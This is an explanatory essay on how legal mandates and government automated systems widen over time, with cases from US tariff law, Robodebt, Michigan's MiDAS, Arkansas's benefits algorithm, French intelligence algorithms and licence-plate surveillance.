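The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. In 2025 President Trump relied on it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. The rates changed often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act did not authorise any tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*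 (2026).

The predecessor of the 1977 statute is an older example of widening. Congress wrote it in 1917 for sanctions against wartime enemies. A House committee complained in 1977 that successive presidents had turned part of it, "through usage, into something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". President Nixon imposed a temporary import surcharge in 1971, and when importers sued, the government defended it under the 1917 statute. A specialised appeals court accepted this in 1975, though only for a limited surcharge. Two years later, Congress reused the older statute's wording on regulating imports in the new one.

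The Trump administration argued that Congress had thereby adopted the 1975 interpretation, but without its limits. The Supreme Court replied that one narrow decision by a lower court could not support that argument. It also rejected as an "attenuated chain" a longer argument that ran from wartime cases through several versions of the 1917 statute to the present one. It did not accept that a president who may block imports entirely must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them, because tariffs raise revenue and so differ "in kind, not degree" from the powers in the statute. On that reasoning, a 1% tariff would be as unlawful as a 145% tariff. Koops similarly reserves the word "transformative" for changes in kind.

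The role of the major questions doctrine is less clear. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it, and the other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* counts at least five opinions that discuss the doctrine, none with majority support on that subject. According to The Regulatory Review, the doctrine now looks more tenuous than before.

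The major questions doctrine has another weakness against gradual change. Courts use it to compare the claimed power with the statute, but they apply it when that power is unusually large, and they are more suspicious when the power is new. In the tariff case, the fact that no president had used the 1977 statute for tariffs in almost fifty years counted against the government. Someone who widens a mandate slowly can avoid both problems, because each step is small and has the previous one as a precedent. No court would treat a county's fraud cut-off as a major question in any case.

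A change in how courts read statutes probably matters more for small steps. From 1984, courts followed the Chevron doctrine, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. The agency could later switch to another reasonable interpretation. The Supreme Court ended this practice in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it since the statute was new.

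The difference soon affected the FCC. After the Comcast decision, the agency had looked for express authority instead, and in 2015 it classified internet access as a telecommunications service, which brought it under the rules for common carriers. The FCC reversed that classification in 2017 and restored it in 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 order and the central part of the 2017 one because it considered the statute unclear enough to allow either classification. In January 2025, after Loper Bright, the Sixth Circuit made its own interpretation of the statute and rejected the 2024 order.

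Loper Bright therefore makes courts return to the baseline more often, because an agency can no longer depart from the best reading of the statute through a series of reasonable reinterpretations. It constrains agencies much less where Congress has explicitly left them a choice. If a statute lets a benefits department take "appropriate measures" against fraud, a court will check that the department stays within that grant and gives sensible reasons. Every extension in the benefits office might pass that check. Loper Bright also concerns federal agencies, while states have their own rules on how far their courts defer to agencies.

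### Purpose and secrecy in British law

British courts ask whether an official used a power to further the policy and objects of the Act that grants it, a principle the House of Lords set out in Padfield v Minister of Agriculture in 1968. In 1975, for example, the price of a colour television licence was about to rise from £12 to £18, and many people renewed early to pay the old price. The Home Office threatened to revoke their licences unless they paid the £6 difference. In Congreve v Home Office, the Court of Appeal held that the Home Office had the power to revoke licences but could not use it to extract money.

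The court looks at the purpose of the original Act, so the number of steps that led to the current use doesn't matter. But this approach, like the six-step test that Ameen and colleagues propose, misses changes that still serve the original purpose, such as a lower cut-off or a stopped payment.

In R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2011), the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by following an unpublished detention policy that conflicted with its published one. Under the published policy, officials were supposed to release foreign nationals who had served a prison sentence and were awaiting deportation, unless there was a reason not to. Between April 2006 and September 2008, officials instead followed an unpublished policy of detaining almost all of them. The Court held that people are entitled to have their case decided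 under the published policy, and to know enough about the policy to argue their case. The two men who brought the appeal had suffered false imprisonment, but most of the justices awarded them only £1 each, because officials would have lawfully detained them under the published policy anyway.

Lumba suits software well because an auditor can compare the published criteria with those the program applies. If the public guidance has a cut-off of 80 and the program uses 75, the mismatch is the same whether the office lowered the cut-off in one step or five. But the comparison will find no mismatch if the office promptly publishes each new version, however far the criteria have moved from what the council approved.

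### Public notice and the Arkansas algorithm

US law also regulates how agencies announce changes. A federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. The final rule can differ from the proposal, since comments would otherwise be pointless, but it must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the people affected should have been able to see the change coming. In Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block (1985), the Department of Agriculture had proposed new limits on the foods that a nutrition programme for mothers and young children would pay for. The proposal discussed sugar in cereal and juice but left flavoured milk on the list. The final rule removed flavoured milk, and an appeals court made the department take comments again because chocolate makers had had no warning.

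The test is stepwise, because it compares a final rule with its own proposal, and the next proposal starts from whatever rule is then in force. The notice-and-comment requirement also has large exceptions, including statements of policy, internal procedures and rules that only interpret existing law. In Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change an interpretive rule without notice and comment, even if it had long held the opposite view.

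Arkansas's Department of Human Services broke the state's own notice requirement when it introduced a benefits algorithm. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for carers who helped severely disabled residents at home. For about 17 years, according to the legal research site Midpage (2017), nurses had used their judgement to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the department began to use software that placed people in tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Recipients sued, alleging that the published notice had not mentioned the new method and that the method had cut their hours by an average of 43% (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017).

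In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system because the recipients were likely to win. In May 2018 the trial judge ruled that the department had not given adequate notice, and banned the algorithm until it did. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the department proposed an emergency rule that same week to allow the algorithm without public notice. The judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the state supreme court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, ruling that the emergency rule had complied with the judge's order.

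The department eventually followed the proper procedure for a new rule. The trial court lifted its ban, and the supreme court dismissed the department's appeal in 2019 because there was nothing left to decide (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). So under this case, an agency must notify the public before it adopts a formula that sets people's benefits, but the case does not limit what the formula may contain.

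### Cut-offs, retraining and prompts

The change in Arkansas was easy to notice because the department replaced the nurses' judgement all at once. Eleven successive cuts of 5% would also have removed 43% of someone's hours (0.95^11 ≈ 0.57), but each would have looked like an adjustment. An agency's duty to announce such adjustments depends mostly on what its published rule contains and how the change affects people. None of these rulings settles this question for software that changes often, so any answer has to rely on analogy.

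Whether an agency can move a cut-off without amending its rule depends largely on the rule's wording. If the benefits office has published a rule with a cut-off of 80, it has to amend the rule before it can use 75. If the rule refers only to "high-risk claims", the manager can probably choose the number. Federal courts also tend to treat instructions about whom to check as internal procedure. In American Hospital Association v. Bowen (1987), the D.C. Circuit allowed the federal health department to direct closer review of certain hospital treatments without notice and comment because the standard for payment stayed the same. The court added that a presumption against certain treatments would have required notice. By that reasoning, the office could lower its cut-off without notice if a flag led only to a phone call, but not if a flag stopped someone's rent support.

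Retraining is harder to classify. A published rule could describe the method, such as predicting undeclared wages from certain data with a model that staff retrain every year. Retraining would then count as applying the rule, even if the new version flagged quite different tenants. If the rule specified one version of the model, every retraining would require an amendment, and few agencies would agree to that. Ledgerwood is of little help here because the department in that case had introduced a new method. To cover retraining, a court would have to look at the results and treat a large enough difference in who gets flagged as a change of rule.

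A change to a language model's written instructions, or prompt, is most like a new page in the staff manual. The office might add a sentence telling the model to count regular transfers from relatives as income, and would probably call this an interpretation of the existing rule, which needs no notice. But American courts often ask whether guidance leaves officials free to decide otherwise. Caseworkers can ignore a page of the manual when it produces an absurd result, whereas the model receives the same sentence with every claim. There is a good argument that the prompt is a binding rule if no caseworker reviews the outcome, but the argument is much weaker if caseworkers do review it and often disagree.

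Agencies already make many changes of this kind without notice. Calo and Citron mention a Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through notice and comment. A workable notice requirement needs a threshold, so that agencies don't have to hold a public consultation every time someone corrects a typo in a prompt. Like the council's 5% limit, the threshold would have to apply to the total change as well as to each edit.

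### Room to adapt

Agencies reply, with some force, that they must deal with facts the legislature did not foresee. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1968. Congress could not have imagined cable television in 1934, but it knew that broadcasting changed quickly and gave the FCC broad powers for that reason. The Court also did not hold the FCC's earlier request for a new law against it, because courts should encourage agencies to ask Congress for clarification. Agencies would have good reason not to ask if a request counted as an admission that they lacked power.

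Legislatures can also take a long time to act. Congress gave the FCC express power over cable 25 years after the FCC first asked for legislation, and by then cable had become a national industry. In the meantime, the FCC could either extend its existing powers or, it feared, watch local stations lose their audience.

The judges in the Comcast case agreed that the FCC needs flexibility, but only in how it uses the powers it has. The government made the same argument in the tariff case, saying that courts should read emergency statutes generously. Chief Justice Roberts, in a part of his opinion that two other justices joined, answered that emergency powers tend to produce emergencies. The first emergency under the 1977 statute, declared over the Iran hostage crisis, is still in force after more than four decades.

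Software can also weaken an agency's case for flexibility. Calo and Citron argue that agencies have their powers because of their expertise and ability to adapt, and that some give up both when they automate. In a federal case about the Arkansas system, officials admitted that they did not know how it worked. A department that does not understand its software can hardly claim that it needs the software to respond to new facts.

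Legislatures can allow quick changes without making them permanent. One US tariff statute lets the president impose an import surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days. A council could similarly let the benefits manager respond to a wave of fraud by lowering the cut-off at once, within a fixed range. The old cut-off would return after six months unless the council voted to keep the new one.

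## What happens to eligibility and fraud rules when they are put into software

Caseworkers can follow an incomplete rule. If the benefits office tells them to check a tenant's wages, they decide what to do when the employer has closed or the payslips cover the wrong month. A programmer has to give the software an instruction for each of these situations, and for when nobody answers the office's letter. These instructions can determine the outcome of more cases than the rule itself, even though they look technical.

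Putting a rule into software can widen it even if nobody intends to change it. An exception that staff made occasionally becomes what the program does whenever information is missing. A mismatch between two databases, once a reason to look into a case, now decides it. The office may also drop the caseworker's check, or match its files against new data and so reach people it would never have looked at. Staff time used to limit all of this, but that limit was never a written rule, so software can remove it without a formal repeal.

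### Income averaging as an occasional practice

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) claimed back welfare payments under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reconstructed how the scheme came about.

Under Australian law, a benefit depends on what the recipient earned each fortnight. Employers told the tax office what they had paid a person over a longer period, often the whole year. DHS had compared the two sets of figures for years, and the Royal Commission found that staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more exact pay records.

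When staff found no such records, they could divide the total wage evenly across the fortnights, which was called income averaging. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the inquiry's report, they did this fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) mentions few known overestimates from this older practice and even fewer complaints.

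Averaging goes wrong when earnings are irregular. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of full-time work, then claims benefits for six months while she earns nothing. Her wages average A$500 over the year's 26 fortnights. She therefore seems to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits, although all her reports were correct.

### How averaging became the rule

By 2014, DHS had far more mismatches than its staff could review. According to one internal email, 260,000 people had mismatches for a single tax year, and there were enough staff for about 30,000 reviews. A minute from June 2014 proposed using averaged tax data to decide what people had been entitled to. The National Anti-Corruption Commission records that the minute acknowledged that departmental policy allowed averaging only "as a last resort", and suggested using the government's deregulation agenda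 to influence that policy. Its writer also mistook a section of the Social Security Act, which allows averaging in specific circumstances, for a general permission.

DHS then compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the legislation, also objected to the plan. In February 2015, DHS told ministers that the law would have to change. But the version that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March no longer mentioned averaging and included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

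The proposal covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, about fourteen times as many a year as staff had been reviewing. DHS would send people the tax figure and ask them to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't disprove the figure, the system averaged it across fortnights and raised a debt, to which DHS could add a 10% penalty. The system did the same when people confirmed the figure because it was their correct income for the year. Nobody warned them that this would assign income to fortnights when they hadn't worked.

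Officials kept calling averaging a last resort. Before 2015, that meant an officer had looked for better evidence and failed to find it. Afterward, it could mean that someone hadn't answered a letter. In a mid-2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to DHS's attempts to contact them, so averaging was likely to be used in most cases.

DHS first had staff run the scheme, then moved it online. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those subject to the online system.

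Meanwhile, lawyers kept returning to the question of whether any of this was legal:

| Date | Adviser | Advice on averaging | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS's own lawyers | It might not be consistent with the legislation | DHS went on developing the proposal |
| Early 2017 | DSS's own lawyers | DHS could use it "as a last resort"; they cited no statute or case | DSS gave this advice to the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme |
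| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, in draft | The law did not permit it as a way to determine entitlement | Nobody at DSS acted on the draft |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor, in draft | It could not establish a debt for a woman with irregular pay who had sued | DHS chose to recalculate her debt from other evidence, and sought a further opinion |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | It could not prove a debt without evidence of steady pay over the same period | In November, the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone |

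The Ombudsman accepted the scheme in April 2017, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

### Was Robodebt gradual?

The main widening came from a single decision in 2015, which made tax data sufficient to raise a debt, left recipients to disprove it, made averaging automatic, removed most of the staff and reached back about five years. In smaller steps, the government added two more tax years later in 2015 and three more in 2016, and a minister approved travel bans for people with debts in 2018. Services Australia, the successor to DHS, acknowledges that the scheme also changed its name several times.

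In 2017, DHS partly reversed the earlier changes by again requiring a member of staff to act before the system averaged anyone's income. Averaging was still used in roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the following years. The human check did not restore the old practice, because staff no longer had to look for better evidence first.

Robodebt also does not fit the pattern in which every extension has a good reason at the time. The Department of Social Services (DSS) had warned against income averaging before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled DSS staff during work on the Cabinet submission, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

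Robodebt resembles slow widening in how officials defended it. Averaging was an old method, so they could say that nothing had changed, and an auditor who compared the formulas before and after 2015 would have agreed. The changes were in when DHS could use the formula and on how many people.

### How a discrepancy became fraud in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, at a cost of $47 million. Fraud normally involves an intention to deceive, whereas a comparison of databases can only show that two figures differ. The claimants in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019, described how MiDAS got from one to the other:

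1. The system took the wages that an employer had reported for a three-month period and spread them evenly over the weeks.
2. If this put wages in a week for which someone had claimed benefits without reporting any, the system treated the difference as possible fraud.
3. It sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account that he or she no longer used.
4. If no answer came within ten days, it made a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

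The first step has the same flaw as Australian averaging. The last step is worse because it treats a failure to respond as evidence of intent. Neither requires changing the legal definition of fraud, so an auditor who read only the statute would have missed the widening.

The data were also unreliable. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in how the system imported data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. The system ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Bridge Michigan reports that it was designed to run this way and that it flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims.

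The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from a state review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system flagged as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) explains. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a lower rate. Of about 28,000 cases then under review, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year. Neither rate necessarily holds for all 53,633 cases, but even the lower one means that nearly half the findings examined were wrong.

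This widening also happened all at once. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, says fraud claims spiked as soon as the system started. The state may have been slow to object because it benefited from the fines. According to the report, a fund made up mostly of fines from fraud cases had grown from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. Shortly before the state's auditor general published a scathing report, the agency began requiring staff to review fraud findings before issuing them.

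### A British tool whose criteria changed out of sight

In both of these cases, investigators could eventually work out what the software had done. A tool that the UK Home Office uses to look for sham marriages, which people enter into to get around immigration law, is harder to judge. It sorts couples who plan to marry into "pass" and "fail", and those who fail can be investigated. Public Law Project's *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* (2021) revealed the tool to outsiders, after the legal charity obtained documents through a freedom of information request.

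In April 2021, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported that the Home Office's tool used eight screening criteria. It later used six, which outsiders learned only through legal correspondence. Nobody can tell from the two numbers whether the Home Office made the change all at once or in stages.

The numbers don't show whether the tool became stricter, either. Dropping two criteria means that fewer couples fail if meeting any one criterion is enough to fail, but more couples fail if they have to meet all of them to fail. The case is therefore good evidence that an agency can change its criteria unseen, but no evidence that this agency widened them.

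Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* reports that a tribunal agreed there would be "some indirect discrimination" in the Home Office's screening system. An Information Tribunal decision records that the Home Office refused to disclose the criteria because it believed publication would make sham marriages harder to detect and deter. That is a fair reason to keep the criteria secret, but a much weaker reason to conceal that they have changed, since someone planning a sham marriage would learn little from the date of a revision.

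### How problems usually come to light

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Governments banned 18 of these in advance or placed a moratorium on them, and many of the 18 were for face recognition. They stopped another 12 during development or after a trial. The remaining 31 were already in use, which makes them the most relevant to the study of widening criteria.

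Of those 31, 17 had attracted investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or a legal challenge. Journalists were often the first to make a system's existence widely known. Across all 61 cases, the most common factor was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked, which played a part in 31. Criticism or protest by civil society groups played a part in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. (Many cases had more than one factor.)

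These figures probably overstate the role of publicity. Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching media reports and public documents, so they would have missed a system that an office quietly switched off. They also studied only systems that somebody stopped. A rule that has widened but does each person little harm may never attract a journalist or a lawsuit, so it would not appear in the study.

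Even when people complain, an agency can correct their cases and leave the rule unchanged. Members of an Australian tribunal set aside several Robodebt debts because averaging alone did not prove that the money was owed. DHS recalculated those debts but otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. The scheme ended only after two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, more than two years after newspapers first reported widely on wrong debts.

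Both kinds of exposure also come late, but the duty to give notice of a new algorithm, which Arkansas breached, applies before anyone loses money. A public register of algorithms would also disclose them that early if agencies kept it up to date.

### A list that grows in public

Over eighteen years, the US Social Security Administration has openly widened the criteria for its Compassionate Allowances programme, which speeds up disability claims from people with very serious conditions. Software helps identify these claims, and staff can often approve them as soon as medical evidence confirms the diagnosis. The list had 50 conditions in 2008 and 287 by August 2024, according to NTD's *Social Security Adds 13 Conditions to Fast-Track Disability Program*, which reports a later expansion to 300. The agency's *Social Security Adds 14 Conditions to Compassionate Allowances List* (2026) announced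 additions in August 2026 that brought the total to 314. The agency has approved more than 1.2 million people through the programme.

Anyone can propose a condition to the Social Security Administration, which also draws on its staff, medical experts, research with the National Institutes of Health and comments from public outreach. The agency announces each addition by name, and its staff manual, the *Program Operations Manual System* (2026), gives the date the latest 14 conditions took effect.

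The Compassionate Allowances list has gradually grown to more than six times its original length. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Expands Compassionate Allowances List* (2024) explains that the programme is for conditions that clearly meet the statutory standard for disability. The 314th condition therefore has to meet that standard, not just resemble the 313th. The additions change how quickly people get a decision, but not the legal test for a disability benefit.

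Mistakes also harm applicants less here than in Australia or Michigan. Someone whose condition is missing from the list can still apply in the ordinary way, though the wait may be long. If the agency lists a condition it shouldn't, the public pays for some benefits that a fuller review might have refused. Recipients have no reason to sue or call a journalist, so the error could last a long time unless the agency rechecked a sample of its fast approvals.

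In 2024 the agency also revised some existing entries, including the one for people waiting for a heart transplant. Revisions do not change the total number of entries, but the agency's announcement marked each one.

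## How surveillance systems gain new purposes and new data

The US Social Security Administration lengthened its list without changing the programme's purpose. Legislatures can also change a system's purpose in public, one statute at a time, and have often done so with surveillance. The French Parliament has voted seven times since 2015 on an intelligence technique that officials call "the algorithm". Each vote produced a published text, so anyone can compare the current rules with the first ones.

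### How the French algorithm works

The algorithm looks for people whom the intelligence services don't yet suspect. It scans connection data, such as who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, as the data pass through the networks of telephone and internet companies. Thillaye (2026), in *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux*, a report for the National Assembly's law committee, describes the procedure:

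1. An intelligence service asks for an algorithm that searches for a certain pattern of behaviour.
2. An independent oversight commission gives its opinion, and the prime minister decides. If the prime minister overrides a negative opinion, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, has to rule on the matter.
3. A unit that reports to the prime minister builds the algorithm to order and runs it. The intelligence services cannot see the data it scans.
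4. When the algorithm finds a match, the prime minister can authorise the services to identify the person, after a second opinion from the commission.
5. The services then have 60 days to use the data.

In 2015 Parliament allowed all this only to prevent terrorism, and only until the end of 2018. The Constitutional Council, which can strike down French laws before they take effect, upheld the technique. Thillaye lists eight guarantees that the Council relied on, six of them procedural. For instance, the government cannot use the emergency procedure to start an algorithm, and a request to renew an algorithm must report how many matches the algorithm produced and how relevant they were. The other two guarantees restricted the system to using connection data and to preventing terrorism.

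### Seven votes in eleven years

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Safeguard added |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Experiment until the end of 2018, on connection data, for terrorism only | To find faint signs of terrorist threats | Two-month limit on a first authorisation; separate permission to identify anyone |
| October 2017 | Extension to the end of 2020 | The first algorithm had only just begun | A new date for the evaluation report |
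| December 2020 | Extension to the end of 2021 | The pandemic had delayed a full debate | None |
| July 2021 | Permanent status; web addresses as new data | The terrorist threat continued, and internet use had changed | Only the prime minister's unit may run the scans |
| July 2024 | Foreign interference and threats to national defence as new purposes | To detect interference by foreign states | Expiry of both purposes on 1 July 2028 |
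| April 2025 | Organised crime as a new purpose (never took effect) | To fight drug trafficking | Only serious offences, mainly drug and arms trafficking |
| August 2026 | Return of web addresses; organised crime as a new purpose | To respond to the Constitutional Council's objections and fight trafficking | Conditions on web addresses; longer reviews; terrorism only from 1 July 2029 |

The 2017 extension can't have been based on results, because technical difficulties had delayed the first algorithm until 12 October of that year, eighteen days before the law that prolonged the experiment. The next extension came a week before the deadline. By 2021 there were at least a few years of experience to draw on, and the oversight commission accepted that the technique should become permanent. But the reason Thillaye reports is that the terrorist threat persisted, which justifies having some means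 of detection but isn't evidence that this one works.

Adding web addresses in 2021 let the algorithm learn more about people. A record that someone connected to a search engine reveals very little, but the full address of the results page usually contains the words they typed. French officials call addresses "mixed" data because they help route a communication but also reveal some of its content.

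*Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois* (Jourda, 2026), an opinion for the Senate's law committee, gives two reasons for that addition. People's use of the internet had changed, and algorithms might one day serve new purposes, such as detecting cyberattacks. The law then allowed algorithms only for counter-terrorism, so Parliament had added data partly for purposes it had not yet approved. Three years later, it allowed algorithms to be used against foreign interference and for national defence, both of which can involve cyberattacks.

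Evidence of this kind can link one step to the next, because the reasoning appears in the legislature's own documents. It doesn't prove that Parliament would have refused the 2024 extension if the algorithm had still used only connection data. Concern about foreign interference had grown a great deal since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that alone may have persuaded Parliament to approve the extension.

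### How a new extension undid an old one

In 2021, nobody asked the Constitutional Council to examine the use of web addresses. The Council got the opportunity in 2025, when Parliament passed a law against drug trafficking that allowed the algorithm to be used against organised crime. In a submission to the Council, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) argued that many of the law's surveillance measures went well beyond drug trafficking.

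On 12 June 2025 the Council struck down the extension to organised crime. It also struck down the use of web addresses, even for terrorism, although that provision had been in force for almost four years. According to Jourda, the Council objected that large-scale analysis of addresses could reveal the content of communications, and that Parliament had not set enough limits on it.

The Council can examine an existing law when a new one amends it or extends its reach. The attempt to add a purpose therefore brought before the Council an earlier addition of data that had escaped review. A court that looked only at the newest step would have asked whether organised crime justified using the algorithm, without questioning the data the algorithm used.

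### What became law in 2026

The government tried again within ten months. Article 18 of a bill to update France's military spending plans restored web addresses and again added organised crime. The National Assembly's *Projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026) records the chamber's final approval of the bill on 1 July 2026. The Constitutional Council cleared the law on 6 August, according to Großwald's *France's Updated LPM Is Law* (2026). The measure is now article 32 of the law of 16 August, published in the official gazette, the Journal officiel (2026).

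Both measures survived, with more conditions than before. An algorithm can look for a web address only if the address meets one of three tests:

- It leads to material related to a threat, such as a page on a terrorist group's website.
- There are serious reasons to believe that people use it for such a threat. Jourda's example is a search query with revealing keywords.
- Its technical features point to a threat, such as a known method of cyberattack.

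These tests limit what the software may look for, but it presumably still has to check a great many addresses to find the few that match. The parliamentary delegation for intelligence, a small group of members with access to secret information, had considered whether the software could separate the routing part of an address from the part that reveals content, but concluded that this was not technically feasible and would make the tool largely useless.

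The oversight commission also now has 30 days to give an opinion on a new algorithm, or 45 if the algorithm uses web addresses, up from 72 hours. If the commission misses the deadline, the algorithm cannot run until the Conseil d'État has ruled.

The six procedural guarantees from 2015 are therefore still in place, and some are stricter. The other two, which limited the algorithm's purpose and data, are gone, at least for now. The algorithm now covers four kinds of threat instead of one, and some of its data reveal what people read and search for. Safeguards in the approval procedure can stop a badly designed algorithm, but they can't restore a purpose limit that Parliament has removed.

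The 2026 law is weaker on changes to an algorithm that is already running. The National Assembly wanted renewals to go through the full procedure for new algorithms if the parameters had changed significantly. The Senate's law committee removed that clause because it feared confusion and wanted the services to be able to make minor changes quickly. It gave the commission seven days to consider any renewal, up from 24 hours. Under the final law, the commission must also be told of every change to the parameters and can make recommendations. A renewal request must include the number of matches and an assessment of their relevance, but nobody has to compare the current parameters with the ones the prime minister first authorised. Even under the Assembly's version, a series of changes could have avoided the full procedure if each was too small to count as significant.

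From 1 July 2029, the law limits the algorithm to terrorism again. That date is an extension for foreign interference and national defence, which were due to drop out a year earlier. The permission to use web addresses has no expiry date, so the algorithm will still be able to use them in terrorism cases after the other purposes lapse.

### Cameras for the Olympics

France also introduced algorithmic video surveillance as an experiment with an end date. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed software to analyse images from cameras and drones at sporting, cultural and recreational events. The software could look for eight kinds of incident, including abandoned objects, crowd surges and people in closed areas, but could not use face recognition. The experiment was to run until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

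An official committee published its evaluation of the results in early 2025. The software was fairly good at detecting people who entered closed areas and vehicles that drove the wrong way, but bad at detecting abandoned objects, which it often confused with street furniture and other harmless things. Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, had already told members of Parliament in September 2024 that he favoured an extension.

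Parliament approved an extension of the experiment to 2027 in a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had too little connection with the original bill. This objection was procedural, so Parliament could try again. A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics then renewed the experiment until 2027, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a group that opposes the technology.

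In 2026 Nuñez, by then interior minister, took a public-security law called RIPOST through Parliament. It extends the experiment to 2030. The original law covered events, and RIPOST adds the surroundings of buildings and other public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. A ministerial order will list the places. An authorisation, once limited to a few weeks, can now last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat continues.

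When surveillance was tied to an event such as a football match, the reason for it ended with the event. A railway station can remain exposed to terrorism for decades, so renewals there could make the surveillance almost permanent, even though the law still describes it as an experiment. La Quadrature du Net expects officials to interpret the risk broadly, since they had already judged it high enough at Taylor Swift concerts to use the software there. How far the surveillance spreads will depend on the ministerial list.

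The joint committee of the two chambers dropped an MP's amendment to legalise software that analyses customers' movements in shops. *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (RTL, 2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of RIPOST on 14 August 2026 but struck down several provisions. The extension of video surveillance remained in the law.

### A single word in an American statute

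In France, Parliament had to amend the law to add a purpose or a type of data, but the United States government obtained a far larger extension through the interpretation of a word already in the law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001 and amended in 2006, let the FBI ask a secret court for records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted that the records of nearly all calls passing through major telephone companies could be relevant. The government argued that analysts needed everyone's records to find a suspect's unknown contacts.

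Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) needed reasonable suspicion to start a search from a particular number, and in 2012 they used fewer than 300 such numbers. But from each one they could follow the calls for three steps. If every phone has contact with 75 others, three steps lead from one number to about 420,000 phones (75^3). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, used this example in a 2014 report. The Board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

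The public learned about the programme only in June 2013, from documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held in ACLU v. Clapper that the statute had never authorised the programme. The judges reasoned that if records could be relevant merely because they might become useful in a future search, the government could collect everyone's financial or medical records on the same grounds. The following month Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection in November 2015.

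### What officers type into a licence-plate database

Licence-plate cameras can gain new purposes without a new statute or even a new interpretation of an existing one. Flock Safety, a US company, sells such cameras to police forces and towns, which can share their data with other agencies across the country. An officer who searches the network must enter a reason, and the system logs the search. A nationwide search appears in the logs of every agency whose cameras it covers, so a public-records request to one small town can reveal what police elsewhere were looking for.

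In May 2025 the news site 404 Media examined about eleven months of logs from Danville, Illinois, and found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. The reporters identified these searches from the reason field, where officers had typed entries such as "immigration" and "ICE" (the federal immigration enforcement agency). Many towns had bought the cameras to deal with car theft and violent crime.

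In November 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed a much larger set of more than 12 million searches, run by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It looked for words such as "protest" and the names of particular demonstrations, and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. These made up less than one in 10,000 of the searches, so the logs don't show that police use the network mainly to watch protesters.

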